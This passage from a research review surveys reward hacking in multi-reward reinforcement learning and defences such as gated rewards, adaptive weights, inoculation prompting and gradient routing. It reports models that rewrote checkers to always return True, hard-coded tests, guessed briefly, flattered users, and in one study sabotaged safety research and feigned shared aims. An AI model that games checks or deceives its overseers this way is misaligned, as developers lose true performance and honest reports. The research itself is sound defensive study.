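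When Wang and colleagues scored answers with their own reward model, their trained model beat SteerLM and an existing version of Mistral-7B trained with DPO at every trade-off between helpfulness and verbosity. On AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 Turbo was the judge, it beat SteerLM but only roughly matched DPO. They suggest that their model fits the reward model closely and that GPT-4 Turbo has different preferences. The same results would be expected if part of the gain came from exploiting the reward model, although AlpacaEval's known bias toward long answers would also disadvantage a model that can be concise. They acknowledge that their method might amplify any bias in the reward model.

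### Where the weights enter the model

Conditional Language Policy, also from 2024, injects the objective weights into the network's attention layers, whereas methods such as *Rewards-in-Context* describe the request in the prompt, as *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) explains. Injecting the weights may make the model follow them more closely, but it doesn't change which outputs receive high reward.

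*Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) studies which objective weights to use when training a single policy that takes any set of weights as input. *Tangent Space Fine-Tuning for Directional Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) returns to helpfulness and verbosity and mixes the two directions after training. One of its two tests scores the generated answers with a reward model built for directional preference alignment. That score shows whether users can control the trade-off, but it can't reveal errors in the reward model itself.

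### When developers fix the weights

Most developers choose one set of weights and train on the weighted sum of the rewards. The policy then receives neither a target nor a weight as input, so the following experiments test combined rewards rather than conditioning. They are still relevant to weight-conditioned models, because such a model optimises a weighted sum at every setting the user can choose.

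Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, show how a sum of two reasonable rewards can ruin performance on the one that matters more. Their mathematical model has a primary reward, such as correctness, and an auxiliary one, such as brevity. Each is either 0 or 1, and the policy chooses among three strategies:

| Strategy | Chance of primary reward | Chance of auxiliary reward | Average sum if η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9 |
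|---|---|---|---|
| Pursue neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pursue the auxiliary reward | η | 1 | 1.10 |
| Pursue the primary reward | η + (1 − η)ρ | η | 1.01 |

The parameter η is the chance that one response earns both rewards, and ρ is the chance that an attempt at the primary reward otherwise succeeds. The auxiliary strategy always earns its reward because a model can always write a short answer, but the primary strategy sometimes fails because the model can't always solve the problem.

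Now let f be any rule that combines the two rewards symmetrically, so that earning only the primary reward pays as much as earning only the auxiliary one. The average advantage of the auxiliary strategy is

$$(1-\eta)(1-\rho)\,\big[f(1,0)-f(0,0)\big]$$

This is positive whenever η and ρ are below one and a single success receives more reward than none. Li and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, the average GRPO update makes the probability of the auxiliary strategy approach one from any starting point. In one of their calculations, the policy initially chose the primary strategy 45% of the time and the auxiliary strategy 5% of the time. The primary strategy became more likely at first, but the auxiliary strategy later replaced it.

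The theorem leaves out the KL penalty, which would stop the policy from abandoning the primary strategy completely. It also doesn't show that abandoning the primary strategy is a mistake. If the developers valued brevity as much as correctness, the auxiliary strategy would be the right choice. If they value correctness nine times as much, the primary strategy is worth 0.83 to them and the auxiliary one 0.19, so the sum has led training to the worse option. A plain sum treats a short wrong answer as being as good as a long correct one, and few developers believe that.

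### Rewarding brevity only when the answer is correct

Li and colleagues tested this on mathematics problems with Qwen3-4B. The auxiliary reward was 1 for any response under 200 tokens. They measured pass@4, the share of problems the model solves at least once in four attempts.

| Training reward | pass@4 | Average tokens | Responses both short and correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.076 | 497 | 0.3% |
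| Correctness only | 0.634 | 310 | 11.8% |
| Plain sum | 0.220 | 9 | 20.7% |
| 0.9 × correctness + 0.1 × brevity | 0.213 | 9 | 20.0% |
| Smaller of the two rewards | 0.219 | 9 | 20.5% |
| Brevity counts only if correct | 0.581 | 175 | 33.2% |

With the plain sum, the model stopped solving problems and wrote only a guess, about nine tokens long. Giving it four attempts instead of one raised its success rate only from 20.7% to 22.0%, so it apparently made much the same guess each time. The last row shows that short correct solutions were possible, but training converged on guessing before the model learned to write them.

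The successful method counts brevity only when the answer is correct. Its reward is

$$R=R_P\,\frac{1+\lambda R_A}{1+\lambda}$$

where R_P and R_A are the primary and auxiliary rewards. With λ = 1, as in the experiments, a wrong answer earns 0 at any length, a long correct answer earns 0.5 and a short correct answer earns 1. L1-Max's reward, which multiplies a length term by correctness, has the same structure. For the two-reward model above, Li and colleagues prove that the gated reward makes GRPO converge to the primary strategy, provided that this strategy sometimes succeeds.

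Giving credit only to responses that earn both rewards did not work. Taking the smaller of the two rewards removes the credit for short wrong answers but also for long correct ones, so a model that can't yet write short solutions earns reward only from lucky guesses.

Giving brevity a small weight failed because of how GRPO scales rewards. Suppose a problem is so hard that all eight responses in a group are wrong, and two of them are short. With a weight of 0.1, the short responses earn 0.1 and the others 0. GRPO then subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation, which gives each short response an advantage of 1.73, the same as it would have with a weight of 0.9 or 0.001. On the hardest problems, the model therefore learns to be brief regardless of the size of the weight. A version of GRPO without the division also collapsed to nine tokens and a pass@4 of 0.212 when the two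 rewards had equal weight, so the division is not the only cause.

Another test gave the auxiliary reward to any negative final answer, imitating a flaw in an automatic checker. Only about 5% of the problems have negative answers. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, Qwen3-4B kept a pass@4 of 0.616, while the smaller Qwen3-1.7B learned to answer almost every problem with a negative number and fell to 0.040, so a weight that is safe for one model may not be safe for another. With the gated reward, both models scored about as well as they did when trained on correctness alone.

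Programming tasks gave similar results. With an auxiliary reward for fast programs, the plain sum lowered Qwen3-4B's pass@4 to 0.350, compared with 0.593 for correctness alone and 0.595 for the gated reward.

Gating requires developers to know which reward to trust. Li and colleagues propose briefly training a copy of the model on each reward alone and trusting the reward that moves the model least from its starting point. They reason that an easily exploited reward pulls the model towards strange new behaviour. This method picked correctness in every setting they tested, but they acknowledge that a reward can move the model very little and still be a poor guide to what developers want. They also tested only primary rewards that check the answer automatically. If the trusted reward were a learned model that overvalues confidence, a confident wrong answer would qualify for the brevity bonus.

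### Adjusting the weights during training

Another approach is to change the weights during training. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) first reproduced the failure with three equally weighted rewards for correctness, format and length. Between training steps 35 and 40, the combined reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while the correctness reward fell from 0.258 to 0.090. Responses became short, well formatted and usually wrong. A wrong response that is short and well formatted gets a combined reward close to 2, while a correct one that breaks the format and length rules gets 1.

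Their method raises the weight of any reward that is lower than the others, unstable or no longer improving. The table gives averages over three mathematics benchmarks for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Weights | Accuracy | Format | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 |
| Fixed and equal | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 |
| Adaptive | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 |

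Training with fixed weights lowered the model's accuracy, while training with adaptive weights raised it. Adaptive weights also gave a lower average across the three columns (66.8 against 75.4), so they are an improvement only if accuracy matters more than the other two, as it surely does here. However, fixed weights did raise the accuracy of DeepSeek-Math-7B, an older model, from 8.5% to 15.9%, and adaptive weights raised it to 18.6%.

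Yuan and colleagues emphasise that this can happen even when none of the individual rewards is faulty. Holmstrom and Milgrom's analysis of employment contracts leads to the same conclusion. A worker who earns as much for an easy task as for a hard one will neglect the hard one when effort spent on one leaves less for the other.

### More rewards in image training

In reinforcement learning for image generators, developers often add more rewards to stop the model from exploiting the first one. In *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026) trained generators on GenEval's automatic check, and the models learned to draw the requested objects and leave out the background. Adding a reward for predicted human preference brought back richer scenes and made the hacking milder and slower to appear. The shortcuts could still become dominant with long enough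 training, so the researchers recommend stopping early.

Liang and colleagues also found that a KL penalty mostly slowed the process. When runs with and without the penalty reached similar rewards, their images showed similar exploits.

Extra rewards help only with faults that at least one of them can detect. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained an image model with four different rewards: a human-preference reward, an object detector, a model that judges whether the image fits the prompt, and the preference reward combined with the detector. The preference reward led to oversaturated colours, and the detector to simple scenes built around the requested objects. Combining the two gave steadier, more moderate gains, but the colours remained oversaturated. In all four settings, the model drew distorted objects, duplicated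 limbs and bodies that merged into one another.

To find out why, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images in which only one image had such defects. The preference reward scored the defect-free image higher in 53% of pairs, barely better than chance. The detector and the prompt judge usually gave both images the same score. No weighting of these three rewards would have discouraged the defects much. A new reward aimed specifically at defects ranked the pairs correctly 80% of the time. Adding it to the preference reward and the detector raised a benchmark's realism score from 0.48 to 0.58 but lowered its aesthetic score from 0.60 to 0.52.

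Other reward models can serve as a check without becoming part of the objective. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, trained an image generator on one reward and compared each image's rank under that reward with its rank under two others. They applied the KL penalty only to the roughly 10% of images that ranked suspiciously high under the training reward by comparison, and they report that this was enough to prevent reward hacking. Training doesn't directly reward the generator for scoring well under the other two models, so there is less pressure to exploit them. But the check can't catch an error that all the reward models share. One of the two was an aesthetic scorer, and in Hong and colleagues' test, a scorer of that name preferred the defective image in 58% of pairs.

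## Conditioning on permission to exploit the reward

In inoculation prompting, developers write training prompts that permit the exploit, for example by asking for code that passes only the visible test. They drop this permission when they deploy the model.

### Why a permitted exploit might stay put

The reward doesn't depend on the permission sentence, so at the optimum it multiplies the exploit's odds by the same factor with or without it. The reference policy tends to follow instructions, so the exploit usually starts from a higher probability when the sentence is present, and permission should make exploitation more common during training. This reasoning applies only to prompts that contain the sentence. If every training prompt contains it, the objective doesn't constrain the policy's behaviour on prompts without it. That behaviour depends on how learning carries over from one prompt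 to another, which the restriction identity doesn't address.

One reason exploitation could stay low on prompts without the permission sentence is that training with the sentence has less to change. Suppose a model exploits a test 1% of the time normally and 90% of the time with permission, and training continues until it does so 99% of the time on the training prompts. Training would have to multiply the odds of exploiting by 9,801 without the sentence, but only by 11 with it. Even if the whole elevenfold increase carried over to normal prompts, exploitation there would rise only from 1% to 10%.

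The other reason is that the model may learn to exploit the reward only when it sees the sentence, so little of the exploitation carries over to prompts without it. Any fixed sentence could have this effect, even an irrelevant one, and useful skills could become just as dependent on the sentence.

### Training on examples of exploits

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the method with supervised fine-tuning, which uses no reward. In one setting, they trained the base version of Qwen-2-7B on programming solutions that hard-coded the result of the one visible test. When the training prompts asked for code that worked only on that test, the model wrote more correct solutions and fewer hard-coded ones than a model trained without the request. With two of the four wordings they tried, it also solved more problems than the starting model, although every training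 example was an exploit. Wichers and colleagues think the model still learned correct syntax and instruction following from those examples.

The method also worked in the other three settings: a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews, agreement with users about arithmetic, and hostile replies on Reddit. Wording mattered a good deal. In the arithmetic setting, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced sycophancy, but the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave" was much less effective.

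Prompts that drew out more of the bad behaviour before training generally gave better protection afterwards, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four comparisons. We would expect this from the calculation above. But the calculation can't explain the Qwen-2-7B result, because none of the prompts made that model exploit the test before training. In a comment on a post about the work, *Inoculation prompting*, a member of the project gives an explanation close to the first one above: the prompt makes the model's behaviour worse than the behaviour in the training data, so training doesn't strengthen a tendency to hack rewards.

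Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) independently proposed the same technique under the same name. They trained a model on answers that were all in Spanish and in capital letters, with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish." Without the instruction, the trained model answered in English but still in capital letters, even though Spanish and capital letters always appeared together in the training data.

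Some of the protection may come from training with any fixed prompt. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (Riché and Warncke, 2026) repeated seven of these setups with irrelevant sentences in place of the inoculation prompt. In models trained on insecure code, one irrelevant sentence greatly reduced emergent misalignment, the tendency of a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour to misbehave in unrelated situations. Replacing the fixed inoculation prompt with many rephrasings removed its protection in that setup. In other setups, a fixed prompt also suppressed a trait that the researchers wanted to keep, and rephrasing the prompt restored it. Each of the paper's results comes from a single training run.

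Permission seems to have an effect beyond that of simply adding an instruction. Wichers and colleagues found that unrelated instructions worked much worse than relevant ones. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that a strong inoculation prompt reduced emergent misalignment from about 7% to 0.3% or less in three models, and that prompts requesting the bad trait worked better than placebo prompts.

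Less exploitation doesn't always mean better answers. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* used a version of the arithmetic test rebuilt to prevent shortcuts and found that inoculated models rarely corrected the user's false claim.

### Permitting the exploit during reinforcement learning

Imitation data contains a fixed set of exploits, but in reinforcement learning the model can find its own and earn reward for them. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (*Countdown-Code*, 2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle and two editable files, one for the answer and one with the code that checked it. The training reward depended mainly on whether the check passed. The true reward, which the researchers measured but never trained on, was whether the answer solved the original puzzle. A model could therefore earn the training reward by rewriting the checker.

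Khalifa and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 15,599 solutions from an OpenAI model, about 1.2% of which cheated. The model almost never cheated after this step, but reinforcement learning with GRPO raised its cheating rate to 96%. In the inoculation run, each training prompt ended with a note describing the loophole, which was that the model could make the checking function always return "True". The model cheated nearly 100% of the time with this note in the prompt and almost never without it. The result was the same for Qwen3-8B.

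In the inoculation run, the true reward fell early in training and only partly recovered. One likely reason is that when every response in a GRPO group cheats and passes, their scores barely differ, so the model learns almost nothing about arithmetic. Subtracting a penalty for cheating let the true reward keep improving. Removing the cheating examples before fine-tuning worked best, with a true reward of about 0.78. Both alternatives require a way to detect cheating, whereas this inoculation prompt required the researchers to know the loophole in advance.

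In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied how learning to reward hack affects a model's behaviour outside the training tasks. According to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), they trained models on programming tasks with exploitable tests. The models learned to exploit the tests and then misbehaved elsewhere, for example by sabotaging safety research and pretending to share their developers' aims. When the training prompt described reward hacking as acceptable, the models still exploited the tests, but the wider misbehaviour didn't follow. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since used inoculation in high-risk parts of Claude Opus 4.6's training and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview.

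Jose and Stastny reproduced the effect with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They took 103 programming problems, made the tests incorrect so that honest solutions would fail, and gave the model hints about how to cheat. Its cheating rate reached about 100%. They then averaged ten measures of misalignment, including scenarios in which the model could blackmail someone or frame a colleague. Models trained without inoculation scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Models whose prompt included "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case" scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat.

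The same message didn't work when the model learned it beforehand. Jose and Stastny trained another copy on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. This copy expressed approval of reward hacking when asked, but after the same reinforcement learning its misalignment scores were higher, between 0.37 and 0.55. They suspect the documents strengthened the model's association between reward hacking and misalignment.

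Jose and Stastny report that one attempted replication, by Golechha and colleagues (2026), found no measurable benefit from inoculation in the models tested.

### Exploitation that survives without permission

Results are also weaker for exploitation itself. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on programming problems whose grader had a flaw: it accepted a test function that the model had written itself. The untrained model never used this loophole. For the inoculation run, they trained with a system prompt that encouraged hacking, and then measured exploitation under four other prompts:

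| Prompt in use | Standard GRPO | Inoculation | Default behaviour preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Programmer" prompt | 49.8% | 42.7% | 0.2% |
| No added system prompt | 41.8% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| Helpful assistant | 54.7% | 45.1% | 0.0% |
| Hacking forbidden | 53.6% | 39.1% | 0.0% |

Inoculation lowered the average under every prompt, but individual runs varied widely, with standard deviations of 10 to 17 percentage points. It also lost most of the accuracy gained from reinforcement learning. Africa and Holmes likewise describe inoculation as only partial protection against reward hacking in reinforcement learning.

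The last column shows Zhao and colleagues' own method, which trained under the "programmer" prompt and added a charge for changing the model's behaviour under the default prompt:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RL}}+w\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x,s_{\emptyset})\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x,s_{\emptyset})\big)$$

Here s∅ is the default prompt and w sets the size of the penalty. Inoculation relies on generalisation to shape behaviour under the default prompt, while this method includes that behaviour in the objective. It almost eliminated exploitation, even under the training prompt, and kept most of the gain in accuracy. An ordinary KL penalty also eliminated exploitation, but it left accuracy close to the untrained model's. This method's penalty did more than confine the exploit to one prompt. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it kept the exploit rare enough that reinforcement learning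 had few chances to reward it.

### What could explain the difference

The permission in *Countdown-Code* described the exact edit that would earn the reward, so the model did not have to discover it. If a prompt only encourages hacking in general, a model that finds a particular trick may learn it as an ordinary programming habit. *Alex Mallen's Shortform* raises this concern about supervised training, where a prompt that permits hacking the tests would not protect against other behavior, such as insulting the user.

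Mallen, who worked on the original study with Wichers, expects general prompts to work better in on-policy reinforcement learning, where the model generates its own training answers after seeing the permission. If an otherwise well-behaved model cheats, the permission is probably the reason, and rewarding the answer should strengthen the link between permission and cheating. Anthropic's reports fit this expectation. But Zhao and colleagues' model also generated its own answers under the training prompt, and the exploit still spread, so on-policy training alone isn't enough.

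The similarity between prompts may also affect how far a learned behaviour spreads. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned 120 models on four behaviours under different system prompts and compared each prompt's effect on the model's internal activations with that of the default prompt. The more the two differed before training, the more closely the learned behaviour stayed with its training prompt, with average correlations of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B. Under one system prompt, reward hacking was normally 34.6 percentage points more common than under other prompts. When they first trained the model to respond to that prompt as it did to the default one, the gap shrank to 2.0 points. A permission sentence that barely changes how the model processes a task may therefore do little to stop reward hacking from spreading to other prompts.

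Model size doesn't explain the pattern well, since inoculation worked on models of 7 and 8 billion parameters in *Countdown-Code*. The studies also measured different things. Jose and Stastny's misalignment scores don't measure how often their inoculated model would still cheat on programming tests without the permission. A model could keep exploiting tests, as Zhao and colleagues' did, without becoming more likely to blackmail anyone.

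### Sampling under one prompt and training under another

Permission can speed up reward hacking because it encourages exploits during training. Recontextualization, which Azarbal and colleagues proposed in 2025, avoids this by using two prompts. As Africa and Holmes describe it, the model generates answers under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour and then trains on them under a prompt that permits it. The model should therefore generate fewer exploits, and when it trains on any that do occur, the prompt permits them.

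Mallen doubts that the second step works as well as ordinary inoculation. If the model cheats despite an instruction not to, permission didn't cause the cheating, and adding permission to the prompt afterwards may not make the model associate the two. Mallen suggests discarding any answer the model would have been unlikely to write with the permission in its prompt. That would remove exploits that the permission doesn't account for, but it would require running the model under both prompts.

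### Telling the model how its answer will be judged

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) uses training prompts that describe the judge's weaknesses without permitting any particular exploit. When the model is in use, the prompt describes a better judge than any used in training.

One experiment used simple addition problems. A user proposed an answer, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had to say whether it was right. The reward depended on the judge's suggestibility, s:

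| | Model agrees | Model disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| User is right | the larger of 1 and s | 0 |
| User is wrong | s | 1 |

During training, s ranged from 0.5 to 1.5. When s is above 1, agreeing with a wrong answer earns more reward than correcting it, and when s is below 1, agreeing earns less. If s averages 1 and the prompt doesn't state it, both choices earn the same reward on average, so training doesn't favor correcting the user. Stating s in the prompt lets the model learn when correcting the user earns more reward.

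Harris and colleagues then set the stated suggestibility to zero, a value absent from the model's training. The model wrongly agreed with the user in 21.6% of cases, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without the label and 47.6% for one trained with shuffled labels. Its accuracy was 73.8%, compared with 51.5% for the model trained without the label. The results with the label are averages over nine training runs. The model learned to use the label in six of them and remained sycophantic in the other three.

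The other experiment used supervised training without a reward. Harris and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on political answers written from four slanted points of view, each labelled with its slant, and then asked for "UNBIASED" answers. An automatic judge rated 64.8% of the results even-handed, compared with 49.8% after training without labels. The original model scored 82.0% on the same request, so the labels prevented less than half of the drop caused by training on the biased data.

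In the addition experiment, unlike in inoculation, the incentive changed with the prompt. Some training prompts already rewarded honest correction, and the model had to extend a pattern from a somewhat suggestible judge to one that wasn't suggestible. Neither experiment shows whether conditioning would work if every judge in training rewarded the same exploit.

### What brings the behaviour back

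With inoculation, the exploit can return when a prompt contains the permission or something the model treats like it, whereas with a length target, padding could return when a prompt had no target. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on data that makes it claim to be Hitler, using the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without inoculation, the model made the claim 31% of the time. With it, seven of ten trained models did so at most 1% of the time when tested without a system prompt. Putting the training prompt back raised the rate to nearly 100%. The prompt "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also brought the claim back at substantial rates, despite meaning the opposite.

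These experiments used supervised training on answers that the model hadn't written itself. When GPT-4.1 was trained on its own false answers, it gave misaligned answers under the exact inoculation prompt 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's answers. It gave none under prompts that merely resembled the inoculation prompt. Training Qwen3-32B on its own false answers didn't help.

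Similar wording only roughly predicts which prompts will act as triggers. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, inoculated Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct against several kinds of harmful advice. The model gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with no system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the training prompt restored. Across many other prompts, the rate correlated at 0.89 with how closely the model's internal activations matched those from training, and at 0.67 with text similarity. Developers who test only obvious paraphrases could therefore miss some triggers.

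Africa and Holmes compared inoculation with methods that block the trigger or delete the behaviour. They trained OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct on hard-coded programming solutions, again by supervised training, and measured how often it hard-coded solutions to new problems:

| Training | Ordinary prompts | Permission or a close variant in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| No inoculation | 87.1% | 93.6% |
| English permission, with clean examples mixed in | 5.7% | 80.9% |
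| Permission as an untypable token | 5.6% | 10.4% |
| Exploit confined to deletable parameters | 4.7% | 5.0% |

Before any training, the model hard-coded 40.1% of its solutions when the prompt gave permission. Inoculation in English doubled that figure and almost eliminated hard-coding without permission, so most of the remaining hard-coding occurred when the prompt allowed it. A programmer may come close to giving that permission by accident, for example by asking a model to "just make the tests pass" without wanting a hard-coded answer.

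For the third row, Africa and Holmes gave the model a new token, trained it to stand for the exploit, used it as the permission, and removed it before deployment. Nobody can type the token, but their analysis of the model's activations indicates that the behaviour is still there. After this treatment, Gemma-4-31B still hard-coded solutions 73.7% of the time when given the permission in English. In another task, on reckless sports advice, an attacker with access to Gemma's weights could find a prompt that restored most of the bad behaviour. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports a similar leak with a token introduced earlier in training, where prompts that didn't contain it still increased misalignment.

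The method in the last row, gradient routing, comes closest to removing reward hacking. It confines what the model learns from flagged examples to separate parameters, which developers then delete, so restoring the permission has almost no effect. But someone has to identify the bad examples first, and the model wrote correct code 49.9% of the time, compared with 60.3% after inoculation in English.
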